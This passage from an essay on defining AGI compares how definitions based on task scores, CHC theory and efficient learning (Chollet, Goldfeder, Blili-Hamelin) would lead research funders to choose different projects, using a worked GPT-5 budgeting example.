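But a laboratory can use human categories to find a weakness without using them to design the fix. It might use a psychological test to discover that a model plans badly, then improve its planning through general reinforcement learning. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from focus. They argue that as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to predict their shapes, but will still benefit from training a system specifically on proteins. The experiments with targeted training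 data mostly support this view, although Marosi and Antal's results suggest that the advantage of specialized training may shrink as general models improve.

### A stock of skills or the ability to learn

A list of scores treats intelligence as the abilities a system has when tested. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, proposed a different definition in 2019. As quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", taking into account what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how difficult it is to generalize to the new tasks. Suppose two programs with the same prior knowledge reach the same level at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. They would get the same score, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

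The definition also affects what a funder should buy. Suppose the data to teach a model one skill costs $100,000. A method that cuts the data needed by 90% would save $90 million for a laboratory that wants to teach 1,000 skills, but only $900,000 for a company that needs ten. The company would probably do better to buy the data. Efficient learning is therefore worth most to those who want a model to have many skills, or who can't predict which skills they will need.

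Goldfeder and colleagues take a similar view and would measure AI by how quickly it learns new tasks. They reject checklists because the skills one could test are endless. They also disagree with Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence, since AI can surpass people without imitating them.

However, measuring the speed of learning also requires a choice of tasks. A model might learn board games quickly and laboratory procedures slowly, and someone has to decide how much each result counts. Goldfeder and colleagues say the tasks should be useful but leave others to define usefulness. In practice, their approach would replace a list of abilities with a list of tasks to learn.

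*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the same problem with the ARC benchmarks, which may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle more than general intelligence. Supporters answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a failure reveals a real weakness. A success is harder to interpret, because a developer can train a model on similar puzzles. New versions of the benchmark also make progress hard to follow. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but these are different tests, so the two results don't show how much faster AI has become at learning.

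### Generality as the goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the pursuit of AGI makes it harder to choose good research goals. They describe six traps:

| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to badly designed experiments and claims that nobody can refute |
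| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present a political or ethical choice as a purely technical one |
| Goal lottery | Luck or financial incentives decide which goals researchers adopt |
| Generality debt | Researchers rely on a system's flexibility to postpone decisions about what it is for |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected communities and experts from other fields have little say in the goals |

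Generality debt is a particular problem for anyone who has to turn a list of gaps into a budget. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including success at many kinds of tasks, success on data unlike the training data, and handling many kinds of input. A funder who asks for a more general model hasn't decided which kind of generality to fund. Success at many kinds of tasks might require data from dozens of professions, while success on unfamiliar data might require a new training method.

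They also cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under this definition, a weakness matters only if it reduces profits. If a model handled a language poorly and few of that language's speakers were paying customers, the weakness would hardly count, even if millions of people spoke the language.

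Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend specific goals, a variety of approaches, and wider participation in setting the goals. They would also divide computing power more evenly among lines of research. They acknowledge the view that researchers could avoid the traps by defining AGI better, and they credit the "Levels of AGI" paper with partly doing so. They reply that people usually want AGI as a single unifying goal, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the term attracts hype however carefully researchers define it.

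This argument is more persuasive as advice to a whole field than to a single laboratory, which may need one goal to coordinate its teams. But a whole field can also benefit from a shared target, as the chip industry did. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that strong consensus can be crucial in some cases, such as climate change, but don't think AI researchers should assume from the start that they need it.

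Goldfeder and colleagues object to generality on technical grounds. A system with limited resources has to divide them among its tasks, and training on one task can make it worse at another. They therefore doubt that an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry could match a specialist at either job. They propose aiming for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything people do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Under this goal, a protein model's inability to fold laundry doesn't count as a gap.

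Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method works best for every possible problem. The theorem has limited relevance because the problems people care about have much in common. They also note that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. GPT-6 Astra is a general model, yet it excels at very hard mathematics.

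They also argue that errors grow exponentially with length in models that generate text piece by piece, but the growing time horizons measured by METR suggest that models often correct their mistakes. The case for specialization is stronger where a task has little in common with the rest of a model's training or where a small, cheap system is good enough. LeCun has also long promoted world models, which the group recommends as a route to its goal.

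### Judging the definitions

In June 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposed a way to judge definitions of AGI before using them to judge AI. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria. The table shows the ratings for definitions based on task performance, economically valuable work, the "Levels of AGI", CHC theory, and efficient learning.

| What the definition should provide | Task performance | Valuable work | Levels of AGI | CHC theory | Efficient learning |
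|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test with a clear result | Partial | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Breadth fixed in advance, or transfer to new conditions | Low | Partial | High | High | High |
| A stated position on whether the AI must set its own goals | Low | Partial | High | Partial | Partial |
| A precise standard of comparison | Low | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Rules that keep results comparable over time | Low | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

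A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. The framework has no total score because a total would hide the disagreements the framework is meant to reveal.

No definition gets a high rating for stable rules. Even CHC theory, which is independent of AI, lets whoever applies it choose the tests, the weights and the rule for combining scores, so its long history supports a particular AGI score less than it may seem to. Even when standard tests allow different people to follow the same procedure, a task may not measure the same ability in a machine as in a person.

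The framework was demonstrated on the claim that existing AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could pass under a definition based on task performance, depending on the choice of tasks, but it failed under the definitions based on CHC theory and on efficient learning. The evidence was the same for all three definitions, so more test results alone could not have settled the disagreement.

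The ratings need independent confirmation because one author selected the definitions and did all the scoring. The criteria are also meant for public verdicts on whether AGI has arrived, and the author acknowledges that forecasting or managing risk would call for different priorities. Setting research budgets would too, because a laboratory needs to know whether a gap has a remedy and what it would cost, and none of the five criteria covers this.

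### One model and one budget under two definitions

Suppose that two laboratories in 2025 can each afford one project to improve GPT-5. Both are considering the same two projects, at the same cost:

- a memory project that would earn half of the available points for long-term memory storage;
- a reasoning project that would halve the model's failures to work out new rules from a few examples.

The first laboratory uses the ten-category score from *A Definition of AGI*. GPT-5's largest gap is in memory storage, where it lost all ten points, so the memory project would add five points. The model lost three points for induction and adaptation, so the reasoning project would add 1.5.

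The second laboratory defines intelligence as efficient learning and measures it with ARC-AGI-2. If GPT-5 scores 15%, which is within the range that Fourati cites, its largest gap is the 85% of puzzles it fails. Halving the failures would raise the score by 42.5 points. The memory project would probably add nothing, because solving one puzzle doesn't require remembering the previous one.

| | Ten-category score | ARC-AGI-2 |
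|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 before either project | 57% | 15% |
| After the memory project | 62% | 15% |
| After the reasoning project | 58.5% | 57.5% |

The first laboratory should choose the memory project, and the second should choose the reasoning project. The laboratories agree on the model's abilities, the costs and the likely results. Their choices differ because they have different ideas of what intelligence is.

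A stricter reading of Chollet's definition counts a model's training as experience. The main problem is then how much more text a model needs than a child does. Neither project would change that, so on this reading the second laboratory should instead look for a way to train models on less data.

Even a small change within one scheme can change which gap is largest. With Reynolds's sample weights for the ten categories, GPT-5 loses 7.0 points in memory storage and 7.2 in working memory, so working memory is the largest gap. With the higher of the two published scores for working memory, that loss falls to 6.0 points and memory storage is the largest gap again. Differences this small don't justify choosing one research program over another.

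### Making the assumptions visible

A funder can start by stating a goal that someone could fail to meet. The goal "improve reasoning" leaves almost every assumption hidden, while "prepare a small company's monthly accounts with no more errors than a qualified accountant" shows whose performance sets the standard and why rhythm and musical judgment don't matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call for specific goals, which would expose assumptions in this way even in a laboratory that kept AGI as its long-term aim.

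The funder can then sort the same failures under two rival schemes, such as human faculties and working conditions, and rank projects under each. If a project ranks near the top of both lists, the case for it doesn't depend much on either set of assumptions. If it ranks high on only one, its supporters should explain why that scheme suits the goal. Comparing the schemes costs little relative to the research, because the funder has to run the tests only once.

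It also helps to settle the weights and the rule for combining scores before testing the models, and to record who chose them and what they stand to gain. If the funder later changes the rules, it should keep the old results and recalculate them under the new rules where possible. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a gap has shrunk or the scheme has changed.

Reviewers need permission to leave a failure unclassified. Otherwise they will tend to put each one in the nearest category, and the scheme will appear to cover everything. Suppose that two reviewers independently sort 200 failures and agree that 30 fit nowhere. Reading those 30 together, they find that in 18 the model did acceptable work but then chose the worse of two drafts. That pattern might justify a new category for judging one's own work, and a small project to find out whether the failures share a cause. The funder should keep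 the full record of each failure, because reviewers can't re-sort the cases from category totals alone.
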